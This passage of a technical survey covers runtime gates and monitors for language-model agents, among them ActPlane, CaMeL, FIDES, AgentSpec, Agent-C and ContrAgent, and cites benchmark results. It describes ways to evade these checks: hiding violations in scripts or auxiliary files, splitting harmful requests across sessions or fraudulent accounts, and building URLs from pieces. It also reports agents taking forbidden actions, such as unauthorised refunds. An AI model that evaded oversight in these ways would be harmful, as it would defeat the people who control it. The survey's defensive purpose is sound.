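The ActPlane system tracks history with labels on processes, files and network addresses. A process that reads a password file gets that file's label. If the process then writes to a second file, that file gets the label too, and so does any process that later reads it. A rule can then block network connections from any process with the label, however many scripts lie between the password file and the connection. Other rules depend on the order of events, such as one that blocks a commit unless the tests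 have passed since the last change to the code.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the rules and had a coding agent generate five traces for each, 190 in all. Two obeyed the rule, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or an auxiliary file that looked harmless. After each trace, a test agent continued for up to five steps and could respond to any refusal. The score is the share of traces in which a language model judged that the test agent had either corrected a violation or finished permitted work without wrongful interference.

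ActPlane was compared with a version of itself that refused without giving reasons, and with three systems that watch only tool calls: a language-model filter, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks labels on data that passes between tools.

| System | Where it watches | Score | Violations corrected (of 114) | Permitted runs disturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | kernel | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |
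| ActPlane without reasons | kernel | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| FIDES | tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| language-model filter | tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| text patterns | tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |

A system that never intervened would have scored 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces needed no correction. The three systems that work at the level of tool calls scored only slightly higher. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but almost never succeeded when the violation was in an auxiliary file.

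The scores, though, depend on both whether a system detected the violation and whether the agent then complied. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, the version without reasons detected 75.4%, and the other three detected between 34% and 40%. Watching the kernel thus accounts for the better detection, and explaining the refusal accounts for most of the difference between 53.7% and 75.8%. When given no reason, the agent complied after fewer than a third of the detected violations.

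Most of the remaining errors came from the rules, which another language model had translated from the projects' instructions. When Zheng and colleagues showed the model the violations its rules had missed and let it revise them once, detection rose to 94.7%. They measured this on the same violations, so detection would probably be lower on new ones.

Even a gate in the kernel misses some things. A rule that stops the program called "git" won't stop a home-made program that does the same job, although the kernel still observes that program's network connection. ActPlane also doesn't examine the contents of files. Its "block" effect refuses an operation beforehand, but its "kill" effect ends the process after the operation, so rules that use "kill" act too late to count as a gate. Acting afterward may be enough for a local commit, which a developer can undo, but not for an email.

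The extra work slowed a replay of agent activity by 1.9% with 32 rules and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4% with 100 rules, so speed is unlikely to be the main objection to such a gate.

### Harm spread over sessions and accounts

If a gate starts a new trace for each session, it cannot see anything the user did in earlier sessions. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains from this. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful objectives, one of which was a phishing kit, in one prompt, in successive messages of one session, or in separate sessions with fresh agents. Success meant obtaining at least half of the components on a checklist. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with successive messages, and 37.4% with separate sessions. Splitting the work made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

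One proposed detector keeps an inventory for each user. Experts list the components of each kind of attack, and the inventory has one bit per component. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the user obtains that component and never changes back. The detector flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components of any one attack. The detector is an automaton whose state persists across sessions, and harmless sessions in between don't lower the count. But because the bits never reset, a user with a varied job could collect enough components over several years to be flagged without planning an attack.

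*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on fragments modelled on 24 real cyber campaigns. A judge that saw one request at a time did little better than chance, because the researchers had deliberately rewritten the fragments until such a judge accepted them. Seven detectors that linked a user's sessions reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A language model wrote the harmless sessions used for comparison, so the detectors may have learned some difference that real users would not show. The detectors also work on records of completed runs, so they are monitors rather than gates.

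An inventory for each user doesn't help if the attacker opens a new account for each part, which happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of roughly 670 per account, and train their own models on the answers.

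Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model. They hid simulated attacks in harmless traffic and compared it with a monitor that judges each conversation separately:

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks noticed | Harmless conversations refused |
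|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts clearly helps, but both monitors get worse as the harmless traffic grows. An attack counts as noticed if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if that request comes late in the attack. The monitor also refuses 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200.

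Real services have far more harmless traffic than the tests in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). Cooperating accounts make up 14% to 50% of the accounts in those tests, but the paper notes that 50 of them would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. Each cooperating account in the tests sends as many queries as a typical user, so only the joint pattern could reveal it.

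Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the same visible requests can come from people who combine their answers elsewhere or from unrelated people who don't. A monitor that sees only the requests must therefore treat both groups alike, however good its detection is. As in the file example, the monitor cannot observe a relevant event, in this case the combining of answers. The service can refuse useful requests, accept some attacks, or find another source of information, such as reliable proof of who is behind each account.

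A company that gates its own agents is in a much better position because it issues the accounts. It can tie the gate's state to whatever the rule covers. A refund limit, for instance, should apply to each customer or to the company's daily total. If it applies to each session, an agent can exceed it by starting a new session.

### Secrets inside permitted calls

Even a gate that receives a report of every call can miss harm in a call's text. Gu and Zhu exclude such harm from their guarantee. Their gate stops a leak that requires a forbidden action, but not one in which a permitted email contains the secret. They also exclude harmful patches that a person approves because they look harmless.

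*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily such a leak occurs without an attacker. A tool returns a record that contains a secret, and the agent later includes the secret in an ordinary message. The paper's remedy is a filter between the agent and its tools that removes protected records and fields before the model reads them.

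In 3,621 trials with simulated business software, a trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the model's answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, without adjusting for tasks completed unsafely.

Among the leaks that got through, four answers contained an exact protected value that the model had never received but had reconstructed from other information. In another trial, the agent learned something from the number of rows that the filter returned. For example, a filter might hide salaries but still let the agent ask how many employees named Jones earn more than $80,000. If there is only one Jones, the count shows whether that person earns more than $80,000, and repeating the query with other amounts narrows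 down the salary.

Secrecy requires that what outsiders receive not depend on the secret at all. Under the standard definition, noninterference, if two runs differ only in the secret, everything visible to outsiders must be the same in both. Removing a field doesn't guarantee this, because it ensures only that one value is absent from one run.

Suppose the secret is whether a company plans layoffs, and the agent reads the plan before it emails a supplier about a meeting:

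| Agent | If there are layoffs | If there are none | Does the email reveal the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Meeting at 3" | "Meeting at 4" | yes |
| B | "Meeting at 3" | "Meeting at 3" | no |

When layoffs are planned, both agents produce the same trace by reading the plan and writing "Meeting at 3". Only agent A leaks the secret, so no test of this trace alone can give the right verdict on both agents.

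The rules in the earlier sections allow or forbid individual traces, whereas noninterference is a requirement on sets of traces, which Michael Clarkson and Schneider called a hyperproperty. Comparing traces is even harder with a language model because it may word the same email differently each time, so the test must be whether the secret changes the probabilities of the possible emails.

In principle, a gate could run the agent twice, once with the real plan and once with a dummy, and send outsiders only the emails from the second run, so those emails could not depend on the secret. But this doubles the number of inference calls, and the gate has to keep the two runs from making the same payment twice.

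### Labels on data

A cheaper method is to record what each piece of data may depend on. CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and FIDES, from Microsoft, both do this. A label might state who may read a value and whether it comes from a trusted source. When a new value depends on several others, only people who may read all of them may read it, and it is trusted only if all of them are:

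| Value | Made from | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquisition plan | company file | staff | yes |
| vendor's page | the web | anyone | no |
| comparison of the two | plan and page | staff | no |
| lunch confirmation | the user's request, which is public here | anyone | yes |

Before each call, the gate checks the labels against the rule. It blocks emailing the comparison to an outsider and allows the lunch confirmation, even if the two messages contain similar words.

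Labelling a language model's output precisely is difficult because any sentence may depend on anything the model has already read. Once the plan is in the model's context, the lunch confirmation would need the label "staff" too, and the labels would be no more precise than the two-state automaton. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping labelled data away from the model that chooses the actions.

In CaMeL, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value and checks the labels before each tool call. If the program needs a date from an untrusted email, a second model without access to tools extracts it. An instruction planted in the email can make that date wrong, but it cannot add a new step to the program. Gu and Zhu describe this as separating control flow from untrusted data.

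FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model picks one tool call after another. When a tool returns restricted or untrusted data, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it. This suits tasks whose steps nobody can plan in advance. However, the model sometimes has to read the data to decide what to do, and its context then takes on the data's restricted or untrusted label.

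Labels also have to cover decisions. If a program sends "Meeting at 3" only when the plan mentions layoffs, the text contains nothing from the plan, but sending the email still reveals that the plan mentions layoffs. The interpreter must therefore add the condition's label to everything that depends on the condition. CaMeL has a stricter mode that does this, but it refuses more actions.

Correct labels can make the gate refuse harmless actions, because they mark any value that may depend on a secret, whether or not it does. Agent B's email would carry the layoff plan's label even though it reveals nothing. Companies also want to publish some results computed from confidential data, such as a yearly total, so someone has to decide when a label can be removed.

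Labels on tool results do not track what happens inside a tool, which explains why FIDES did poorly when Zheng and colleagues hid violations inside scripts. Labels in the kernel do track what a script does, but they cannot distinguish one sentence in the model's context from another. An agent that runs scripts and handles confidential text therefore needs both kinds of label.

### From the model to the running system

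A proof that a supervisor is safe applies only to the model. Gu and Zhu give four conditions under which their proof also holds for the running system. They link each real situation, including its files, messages and passwords, to the model state that describes it. Each condition has its own way of failing, and the fourth has two:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. The model's first state describes the real situation at the start. | The model starts with an approval that no person gave. |
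| 2. After every step, the model's new state describes the new real situation. | The gate records the deletion of the live database as the deletion of a test copy. |
| 3. If the model's state is not forbidden, the real situation is safe. | Nobody has listed a leaked password as a forbidden outcome. |
| 4a. Every action of the agent that matters goes through the gate. | The agent contacts the deployment service from a command line. |
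| 4b. Every outside event reaches the gate from an authenticated source. | An incident freezes releases, but nobody tells the gate. |

The proof goes through the run one step at a time. The model and the real system match at the start by condition 1. Each later step is an action the gate allowed, an outside event it recorded, or an internal step such as reasoning, by condition 4. Condition 2 keeps the model and the system matched after each step. The supervisor keeps the model out of forbidden states, so the real situation is safe by condition 3.

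Condition 4b is an assumption about observability, and a sandbox can't enforce it. Gu and Zhu distinguish three kinds of outside event. The gate receives the result of a tool call because it made the call. A human approval can be made to count only if the person gives it through the gate's own interface. Another system has to report anything else, such as an incident or a completed rollout.

Gu and Zhu's gate halts when it receives an event that its model does not allow, but an event that never arrives cannot cause a halt. A late report of an incident may not cause one either, because the model allows an incident at any time. The gate would then record the freeze only after the release had gone live. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the gate check the incident system for a freeze before it allows a release. If the incident system doesn't respond, the gate's state estimate includes a freeze,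 and the gate should refuse the release.

Condition 2 also requires the gate to handle actions and events one at a time. Suppose two agents ask to deploy when only one approval is left. If the gate checks both requests before it records either deployment, it finds the approval unused each time and allows both. The error is visible only in the combined trace, which has two deployments on one approval, because each agent's trace contains a single deployment.

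## Growth in the number of states

A gate shared by several agents has to judge their combined trace, so a full model must cover every combination of what they may be doing. Suppose ten patches are waiting for release, and each is untested, tested, approved or deployed. If the patches progress independently, each additional patch multiplies the number of joint states by four:

| Patches | Joint states |
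|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4⁵ = 1,024 |
| 10 | 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion |

Rules also multiply the number of states. Ten rules, each with a two-state automaton, can turn the million states for ten patches into about a billion. The actual number is often smaller because some combinations can never occur.

Engineers call this growth state explosion. It can make synthesis, which means computing a supervisor from a plant and a specification, infeasible even when the algorithm is efficient. For a fixed set of events, Ramadge and Wonham bound the time to find the largest controllable part of a rule by a multiple of *m*²*n*², where *m* is the number of states in the plant and *n* the number in the rule's automaton. Doubling *m* only quadruples this bound, but each new patch quadruples *m* and so multiplies the bound by sixteen. Going from ten patches to twenty therefore multiplies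 the bound by about a trillion.

### Why a better algorithm is unlikely to help

The state space grows exponentially with the number of components plus the number of rules. Gohari and Wonham (2000), in *On the complexity of supervisory control design in the RW framework*, showed that no program is likely to avoid building all the combinations in general. A polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely to exist if the plant has many components running at once, or if many rules must all hold.

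"Very unlikely" is based on a conjecture. The problems are NP-hard, so a fast method for them would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as timetabling, that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

In *On the Computational Complexity of the Verification of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (2002), Rohloff and Lafortune proved the stronger result that many checks of a supervisor for a plant made of components are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. Keeping the components separate may therefore save a lot of memory but probably not enough time. Their later paper, *PSPACE-completeness of modular supervisory control problems* (2005), shows that deciding whether a suitable supervisor exists is just as hard.

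The proof shows why simple automata can be hard to analyse together. It treats a trace as a series of snapshots of a computer's memory. Each small automaton checks that three neighbouring memory cells change correctly from one snapshot to the next. Together, the automata accept a complete series of snapshots only if it records a correct computation. A fast way to analyse their joint behaviour would therefore also predict the result of any computation that fits in that memory.

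Some questions about the components are easy to answer. Suppose an action goes ahead only if every gate allows it. If one automaton describes the required behaviour, a program can check that the gates allow all of it by testing them one at a time. Checking that the gates together allow only safe behaviour is PSPACE-complete, because gates that are each too lenient alone may still be safe in combination.

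Some rules also remain easy to compute with because of their form. Ramadge and Wonham consider a limit on how many independent components may be in certain states at once, such as at most two of ten agents writing to a database. A program can find a maximally permissive supervisor for this limit in time polynomial in the number of components and their size. This result no longer holds if the components share even one event, unless shared events are further restricted.

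### Hidden events make it worse

With partial observation, even a small plant can need an enormous supervisor. In *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, Tsitsiklis (1987) constructed a family of examples much like this one. A reviewer secretly picks one of 30 files before the run. The agent goes through the files in order, and the gate observes which ones it changes. The reviewer then names the file, and the gate must refuse publication if the agent changed it.

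The plant needs fewer than 2,000 states, because it only has to record the reviewer's choice, the agent's position in the list, and whether the agent changed the chosen file. The gate doesn't receive the choice in advance, so it has to record whether the agent changed each of the 30 files, which takes 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. No two of these states can be merged. If two histories that differ on file 12 led to the same state, the gate would make the same decision after both when the reviewer named file 12, and one of those decisions would be wrong.

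The gate can store 30 yes-or-no values and read the relevant one when the reviewer names the file, so it doesn't need a lookup table with a billion rows, which would be impractical. A huge number of states makes it hard to calculate in advance, but the gate itself can still be small.

Tsitsiklis also found that a program can quickly decide whether some supervisor produces exactly a given set of traces under partial observation. Small changes make the problem hard. If the designer instead specifies some traces that the supervisor must allow and a larger set that it must stay within, no polynomial-time method exists unless all NP problems have one. Deciding whether a supervisor can prevent deadlock is PSPACE-hard.

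### The patient table of an MRI scanner

Komenda and Masopust measured how much time separate supervisors save. Their model of an MRI scanner's patient table has four components with 15, 128, 1 and 2 states, which gives 3,840 combinations. The largest of its four requirements has 256 states. Combining that requirement with the components gives up to 983,040 states, even before accounting for hidden events.

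| Requirement | Components involved | Time for separate supervisors | Time for one combined supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| vertical movement | 1 | 0.01 s | – |
| horizontal movement | 1 | 0.03 s | – |
| both movements together | 3 | 2.66 s | 9.37 s |
| user interface | 4 | 2.72 s | ran out of memory |
| all four requirements | 4 | 5.42 s | 4,006 s |

The nine separate supervisors have 3,334 states in total, against 68,672 for the combined one, and Komenda and Masopust checked that both allow the same behaviour. The calculation for the user-interface requirement alone ran out of memory after 65 minutes on a laptop with 15 GB. The calculation for all four requirements finished, probably because the other three rule out many combinations that the user-interface requirement allows.

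The original model assumed that the supervisor observes everything. Komenda and Masopust chose which events to hide from it. Their theorem requires the events that link the components to be observable, so they hid none of those. The timings therefore show how much time separation saves when this condition holds, but not how often it holds in practice.

### Supervisors that must not block one another

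Separate supervisors are safe together if each is safe alone, because each still prevents any action that would break its own rule. But they may block one another, as when the earlier testing gate waited for an approval while the approval gate waited for the tests. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) reports that no efficient algorithm is known for checking whether nonblocking automata remain nonblocking when they run together, and that experts believe none exists. If supervisors conflict, a designer can compute another supervisor, called a coordinator, that prevents the conflict.

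*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) shows how to avoid the check for some systems. Each rule has the form "this action needs that condition", for example "deploying needs passed tests". An arrow runs from the component that performs the action to each component in the condition. If the arrows form no loop and the model meets a few other conditions, the rules already form a nonblocking and maximally permissive supervisor, so there is no need to compute one. The testing and approval gates form a loop because each depends on the other. Some loops are harmless, but a program has to examine them and any components that depend on them.

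Goorden and colleagues simplified a model of a Dutch road tunnel's controls, including its lighting, ventilation and barriers, before computing a supervisor for it. The full model has 492 components, 1,668 rules and 1.87 × 10²²⁶ joint states. Removing the parts that needed no synthesis left 157 components and 1,312 rules. The reduced model still has about 10⁸⁷ states, but a program computed a single supervisor for it in 19.4 seconds. On the full model, one competing method ran out of memory. Another produced separate supervisors in 220 seconds, but two programs then ran out of memory while checking whether those supervisors blocked one another.

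The result also requires that the components share no events and that each can get from any of its states to any other. A tunnel barrier meets the second condition because it can open and close indefinitely. The two-state automaton for a confidential file has no way back from "read", so the result doesn't apply. The rule can leave the agent stuck if its task requires sending an outside email after reading the file.

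### Working with parts, formulas and summaries

Compositional synthesis combines the components gradually and simplifies after each step. In *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025) use this procedure:

1. Combine a few components.
2. Compute a controller that keeps them out of states from which the goal is impossible. For now, assume that it can refuse any event shared with the remaining components, because those components may prevent the event.
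3. Merge states whose differences don't matter to the remaining components, and put the smaller model back among them. If the assumption in step 2 could fail, mark that case as a dead end.
4. Repeat until only one problem is left, solve it, and run all the controllers together.

In a small worked example, the largest model the program has to solve has 5 states instead of 22. On larger problems, the method did better than the ordinary method of building the whole plant in 8 of 10 problem families, and in 4 families it solved problems at least 1,000 times larger. Doubling the memory from 8 to 16 GB let the ordinary method solve less than 5% more problems.

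The method works best when each step makes some events internal, so that the program can hide them. In an air-traffic problem, the program began by combining monitors for different altitudes. These monitors hardly interact, so the intermediate model grew almost as fast as the full product. The program solved 20 of the 45 solvable versions, while the ordinary method solved 35. Gagliardi and colleagues always combined the first two components on the list, and they expect a better order to help.

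Symbolic representation lets a computer handle 10⁸⁷ states in seconds. The program stores a condition that all the states satisfy instead of listing them. For ten patches, the condition "every deployed patch has passed its tests" takes ten short checks, however many states satisfy it. The usual format is a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once.

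This format needs a regular model and a good order for the questions. For example, a diagram that checks whether two lists of 20 bits are identical stays small if it compares them pair by pair, but needs over a million branches if it reads the whole first list before the second. Symbolic tools can also reduce the advantage of dividing the problem. With one such tool, Gagliardi and colleagues solved the same number of problems whether they divided the plant or treated it as a whole, and treating it as a whole was about 20% faster. With another tool, treating the plant as a whole took over 50% longer.

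Abstraction leaves out detail that the rule doesn't need. If the ten patches all follow the same rules, a model can record how many patches are at each stage instead of which ones. With four stages, this reduces 1,048,576 joint states to 286. As Moor, Baier and Wittmann (2013) describe the condition for abstraction, a controller computed for the simpler plant must also meet its objectives on the original one. Counting by stage fails this test if patch 7 must go out before patch 8. Even when the counts are enough for the calculation, the gate must track during the run which patch a person approved.

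Monitor places, the counters introduced earlier for limits on totals, need no list of states at all.

### Tracking a rule without a plant

State explosion is a problem for synthesis, which many gates do not perform. A gate that tracks ten two-state rules stores ten bits. For each proposed action, it looks up each rule's next state and refuses the action if any rule forbids it. It does not need to build the 1,024 combinations of rule states or model what the agent or its surroundings might do next. Checking a hundred rules takes about ten times as much work as checking ten.

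Without a plant, though, the gate can answer only one of these questions:

| Question | Rules alone | Rules and plant |
|---|---|---|
| Does this action break a rule now? | yes | yes |
| Could an event that the gate cannot refuse break a rule afterwards? | no | yes |
| Is there still a way to finish the task? | no | yes |
| Can any gate enforce the rules and leave the task possible? | no | yes |

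A designer can partly make up for this by assuming that every event the gate cannot refuse may happen at any time. This assumption is the crudest possible plant model, and it adds no states to the rule's automaton. It is enough for the earlier shared-folder example, because the scheduled job can copy the folder at any moment.

Under the same assumption, no gate could enforce the rule against software releases during a freeze, because a rollout might finish during the freeze even if nobody had started one. A crude plant can therefore make a gate too strict or make an enforceable rule look unenforceable.

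A gate can also keep a detailed plant and explore only part of it during the run. To guarantee safety, the gate needs to follow the chains of uncontrollable events that could come after the proposed action, and refuse the action if any chain reaches a forbidden state. For the folder, this means looking one event ahead. But when several components are active, the chains can branch into very many states. Checking that the agent can finish is also harder, because the path to the end may be long and include many of the agent's own choices.

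Often the designer can do the demanding calculation once, on a small model, and give the gate only the resulting rule. If the ten patches don't affect one another, the designer can compute a supervisor for one patch and use a copy of it for each. If the patches compete for one release slot, the designer has to check the copies together, because each copy may treat the slot as free.

### When the number of states has no limit

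All these methods assume either a finite plant or a special kind of rule. If an agent can create files, accounts and other agents, its state may have no maximum size, and a program may then be unable to answer the safety question even with unlimited time.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved this for access permissions in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also have columns, because one subject can hold rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example:

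- If Ana owns a file, Ana may give Ben the right to read it.
- Any subject may create a file and become its owner.

Every command checks its own conditions, so each step is authorised. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right, such as "read", into a cell that did not contain it. No program can answer this correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

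The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. A right that the subject holds over itself represents the symbol on the square, and a right over the next subject records which square comes next. Another right marks the machine's position and internal state. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights, and a further command creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

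The designer of this table makes the leaked right represent the machine's final state. A command can then leak the right exactly when the machine reaches that state. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in general whether a machine will ever stop, so none can decide in general whether the right will leak.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found restrictions that make the question decidable. One is to forbid commands that create subjects or objects. The table then has a fixed size and finitely many possible contents, so a program can search them all. The search may still be infeasible, because the problem is PSPACE-complete and 5 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights give 2³⁰⁰ possible tables.

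Another restriction is that each command may make only one change to the table. A command can then create a subject or grant a right, but not both, so it can't tie a new subject to an existing one as it creates it. One new subject can therefore stand in for any number of them, and the program only has to check sequences up to a known length. The restriction is severe, because even "create a file and become its owner" makes two changes. Harrison and Ruzzo proved in 1978 that the question remains undecidable if the only restriction is a ban on removing rights and objects.

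The theorem is about predicting leaks for arbitrary sets of commands. A gate can still refuse the command that would put a forbidden right into a cell, as long as every such command goes through the gate. A proof may also be possible for a particular system. Suppose a company lets an agent create other agents but only give them rights that it has itself, and nobody else grants them any. The first agent's descendants can then never get a right that the first agent never had. This is true when there are no descendants, and each permitted step keeps it true, so the proof covers any number of agents without listing the states.

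## Temporal rules enforced on language-model agents

Most gates researchers have built for language-model agents track rules without a plant. This avoids the growth in states, but the gates cannot determine whether an event outside their control might break a rule later. Four systems published between March 2025 and October 2026 show how much such gates can do, and the newest restores part of the plant.

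### AgentSpec: a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer. The check is a list of yes-or-no conditions, and the response follows if all of them are true. In the paper's example, if the recipient of a proposed transfer isn't a verified family member, the response is to ask the user. A request to send $100 to Bob goes straight through if Bob is the user's son, but not if Bob is a new colleague.

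The gate runs before an action, after its result, and when the agent declares the task finished. It can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and have it choose again.

Each condition is a Python function that can read the run so far, so a rule can depend on earlier events. But the language has no temporal operators such as "once" or "since", so a developer who wants to require tests before deployment has to write code that searches the run for them.

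In one of the experiments, the gate does need to know the robot's earlier steps. A household robot plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop, and pour. The last step doesn't name a target, so the gate has to infer it from the earlier ones. The rule stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants.

The robot tasks come from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark with 250 risky tasks in ten hazard categories. Without the gate, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. With hand-written rules, it carried out none, and the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues also tested eight scenarios in which a self-driving system had broken a traffic rule or got stuck, and they report full compliance when their rules were in force. They report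 that the added time was in the range of milliseconds.

For code, Wang and colleagues used the 750 risky instructions of RedCode-Exec. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits if one excludes two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested bug, which leaves 333 flagged out of 364. Wang and colleagues also acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

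The rules were written from descriptions of the same risks, so these results show that the language can express suitable rules, but not that the rules would catch a harm nobody had described. The code checks are also fairly shallow. One searches a program's text for web addresses that aren't on an approved list, so a program that assembles an address from pieces could probably get past it.

### Agent-C: a solver that checks the call as the model writes it

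*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate whose rule language can require one call to come before or after another and can compare the arguments of the two. For example, a shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. The trace may not show who owns an order, so the tool's developer supplies a read-only function that fetches the owner from the shop's database.

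The gate combines the rules, the trace and the proposed call into one logical formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds a way for the run to continue that satisfies every rule, the call goes ahead.

When the gate rejects a call from an open-weight model, it can delete the call and have the model write another from the same point. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so the gate has to prompt the model again from the beginning. After a fixed number of failures, the gate records an error message that the model reads before its next attempt. Deleting and rewriting works better. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, re-prompting instead lowered completion from 42.1% to 36.5% and raised the average output from 359 to 600 tokens.

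The experiments used τ-bench, in which another language model plays a customer of a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). Each figure averages three trials:

| Model | Retail: followed policy without the gate | Retail: completed, without → with | Airline: followed policy without the gate | Airline: completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% → 42.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
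| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 17.5% → 52.8% | 30.7% | 14.7% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 35.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

With the gate, every model followed the policy in 100% of tasks. Any gate that enforces a policy exactly will get this score on a test of the same policy, so the result shows that the gate works, not that the rules are right. Completion also rose, but a task counts as completed only if the agent followed the policy, so an ungated agent that reached the right result by a forbidden route scores zero. This definition may account for part of the Qwen models' large gain.

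Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Without the gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 5 of the 17 retail tasks. With the gate, no model did so in either domain.

The Agent-C paper also tests the same policies written as AgentSpec rules. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec kept the agent within the policy in 84% of retail tasks and 79% of airline tasks. The paper says that AgentSpec rules can't refer to the data the tools hold, but it doesn't measure whether this caused the violations. The agent completed 38.7% of airline tasks with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C.

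An ordinary task took Qwen3-32B an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a gate.

Agent-C is weaker at enforcing duties, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. Z3 lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent ends the session first, the gate marks the run as having ended in error but doesn't close the file. The safety proof for whole runs covers only those without that mark. The method also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. A colleague who cancels an order just after the gate has checked it would break that assumption.

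### ContrAgent: assumptions and guarantees

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent (September 2026), which writes each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption covers what the environment must supply, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service, and the guarantee covers what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If either fails, the gate can report which one.

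ContrAgent's inputs are tool calls, their results, the text the model reads and writes, and running counts. Fixed tests turn these into yes-or-no values, such as "the agent is calling the refund tool" and "the amount is at most $42". The counts allow a rule like "at most two transfers". A rule that executions never exceed approvals would need a new quantity, the difference between two counts, which is not among those listed.

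After each event, the gate rewrites every formula as whatever remains to be satisfied. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow each refund. After a refund, a confirmation is due, and once the agent sends it, nothing is due until the next refund. If a proposed call would reduce a formula to "false", the gate refuses the call and restores the formula's previous version. The work per event doesn't grow with the length of the run.

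The agent receives the name of the rule, a short reason, and sometimes the step it should take first. A developer can also have the gate substitute a safe action or call a person. The gate can withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo what the tool has done. If a rule requires a particular action immediately after another, the gate refuses everything else. If the action is due only "eventually", the gate reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent stops anyway.

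The live test used SOPBench, which gives agents customer-service procedures to follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The procedure permitted some of the tasks and forbade others:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedure and no gate | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
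| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

(Averages over the seven domains and three trials. The median task took 1.96 seconds with neither procedure nor gate.)

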